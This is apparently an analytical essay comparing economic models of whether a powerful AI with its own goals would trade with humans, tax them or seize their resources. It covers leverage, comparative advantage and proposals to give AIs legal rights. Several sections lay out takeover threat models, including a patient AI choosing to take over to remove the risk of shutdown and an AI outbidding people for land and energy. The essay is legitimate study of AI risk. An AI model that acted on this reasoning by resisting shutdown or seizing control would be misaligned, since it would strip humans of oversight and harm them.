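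Suppose an AI could gain 50 by seizing everything now, or 10 a year by trading, and each year's gain counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. Trade is then worth 100 in total, so the AI chooses to trade. If humans have less to offer and the gains from trade fall to 2 a year, trade is worth only 20, and the AI gains more by seizing everything. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the proposal depends on humans continuing to provide something valuable.

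Salib and Goldstein think humans may still be worth trading with even after AI surpasses them at every task, partly because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 10 cables in an hour, while a person can write one report or inspect one cable. The AI could write ten reports in the time it takes to inspect a cable, so it gains by giving a person fewer than ten reports in exchange for inspecting one.

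This works only while something else limits the number of AI systems. The AI can inspect a cable in six minutes, so if the land and energy that support a person for an hour could run another copy of the AI for more than six minutes, replacing the person would yield more inspected cables. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who defends the argument from comparative advantage, accepts an exception of this kind. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows that θ is below 1, but humans with no other leverage need 1 − θ to exceed *x*_h.

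Rights would also affect both kinds of leverage. An AI with property has something a court can take away, which raises γ. But the AI could use its earnings to buy chips, power stations and robots, which would raise θ. Whether this made humans safer would depend on which effect was larger, and on whether courts could still enforce their judgments against an AI that owned such things.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI an inalienable right to its weights and to the compute it needs to exist. Humans would then give up some of their best means of restraining it. The paper argues that even a superintelligent AI would remain loyal, partly because the contract would protect it from other AIs as well as from humans. But an AI that could protect itself more easily without the contract would not need it.

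Salib and Goldstein call these rights "not a panacea". According to Mohseni, they set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Their argument is much more persuasive for an AI that still needs people to keep its power stations running. Mohseni also expects trade to protect humans while they have enough leverage, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

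### Three reasons for a stronger AI to hold back

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers the harder case of an AI that is much stronger than humans, gives no weight to their welfare and wants what they produce. The paper begins with an AI that humans can still punish. Such an AI will trade instead of stealing if the threat of punishment is credible, which requires that punishing it costs humans less than letting it steal. If humans depend on the AI so heavily that a shutdown would cost them $200 billion, they will tolerate a $50 billion theft, so their dependence frees the AI in this way too.

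Thompson then removes the possibility of punishment but gives the AI equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people will move some of their production to an area controlled by another AI that takes less. Suppose taking everything brings 100 now but only 10 in each later period, while taking a moderate amount brings 40 in every period. By taking the moderate amount, the AI gives up 60 now and gains 30 in every later period. It will do so if it values each period at least two-thirds as much as the one before.

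If all the AIs collude, or one defeats the others, people have nowhere to go. Thompson argues that the dominant AI would then have what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output. People who expect to lose everything will produce little, so a patient AI would tax them and leave them enough that they keep working, as a far-sighted autocrat would. The calculation is the same as before, except that future output falls because people lose the incentive to produce rather than because they leave. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it could live indefinitely.

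Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one chance to take from humans, so it doesn't care what they produce afterwards. People can respond by producing only enough to survive, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose trade would bring it 50 in the next period, and ignoring humans would bring it 30 now. It will pay if it values the next period at least 60 percent as much as the present one. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

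Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans have no credible sanctions and no exit, and the AI is impatient. But he sets a low standard for success. He admits that his argument also covers slavery, since a slave-owner who wants more output has reason to keep slaves fed and healthy. By Mohseni's standard, humans kept that way would have lost badly.

### When the AI needs nothing from people

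All three of Thompson's mechanisms depend on human output being worth more to the AI than the resources people use. If the AI could use the same land and energy better itself, seizing them would raise its later income. If taking everything in the example brought 100 now and 45 in each later period, while moderation still brought 40, the AI would earn more in every period by taking everything, so no amount of patience would make it hold back.

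Farmers had an encompassing interest in their horses and took good care of them, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and cars replaced them. Mohseni points to similar cases in biology. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, structures that most complex cells depend on, after it acquired another way to do their work.

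Competition between AIs doesn't solve this problem. In Mohseni's model, rival AIs bid up the human share, but never above 1 − θ, which falls to zero when they no longer need people. Withholding output would then stop working too, because the AI would lose nothing. Even while the AI still needed some output, all producers would have to withhold it together, or the AI could buy from the first to give in.

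Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI only briefly. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might harm people through side effects such as pollution, and that people might be able to pay it to stop. They would have to offer something it wanted and could not take. It's hard to see what that would be unless humans could still defend their property, in which case they would still have leverage.

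An AI that needs nothing from people might leave them alone. The writer Matthew Barnett has argued that such an AI would also have less reason to harm them, and Mohseni agrees, provided the AI can get what it wants without taking what people have. But if its goal is insatiable, it will compete with them for land, energy and materials. It could outbid people for what they need to live, without having to attack anyone.

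### Does patience help?

Thompson relies on patience to restrain the AI. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds that patience can have the opposite effect when humans might shut the AI down. In his model, the AI receives a reward of 1 for each period it runs. It can cooperate and accept a constant risk of shutdown, or give up some reward to take over and remove the risk permanently.

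With a 1 percent risk in each period, cooperation is worth about 50 to an AI that values each period 99 percent as much as the one before. Taking over is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in doing so, so it takes over unless that loss exceeds about 49. An AI that values each period only half as much as the one before cooperates, because cooperation is worth about 2 to it and taking over is worth at most 1.

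Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it might fail, and failure meant immediate shutdown, the patient AI would need at least a 51 percent chance of success, even if the attempt did not otherwise reduce its payoff. A system too weak to have that chance would therefore keep cooperating. The result also no longer holds if the AI faces no risk of shutdown, because cooperation is then worth 100.

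These two results are compatible because the AIs face different threats. Thompson's dominant AI has a secure future and wants to keep receiving human output, while Saklakov's could lose its future if humans switch it off. Containment creates the second situation. An off switch gives humans leverage, but it also gives a patient AI a reason to get rid of the humans or the switch. Humans could reduce that motive by promising never to use the switch, but they would then have less leverage, and the AI might not believe them.

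### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the disagreement is about whether θ will ever reach 1. It is surely low today, since AI systems could not run the chip supply chain by themselves. Mohseni expects it to rise as AI learns to do more human work and robots take over that supply chain, but he assumes this and does not prove it. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case exchange could protect people indefinitely.

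The answer also depends on the AI's goals. If they were limited, humans would need much less leverage to remain safe, and economic growth might shrink the share of resources needed to support humans. Growth doesn't help if the AI has a use for every additional resource and does not care about people.

The disagreement also depends on who would enforce the rules after humans had lost their leverage. Courts could protect people's property from a much stronger AI only if something even stronger enforced their decisions. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would have to be another AI, whose goals would then matter, or a constraint inside the first AI. Either would bring back the alignment problem, which trade and law were supposed to avoid.

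Nobody has tested these models empirically, because humans have never bargained with an AI that has its own goals. Mohseni's 32,768 calculations show only what follows from his equations, and he warns that the results are not probabilities. The bargaining model is hard to test against single cases even for wars between states. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 critique, compares explaining an individual war this way to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.
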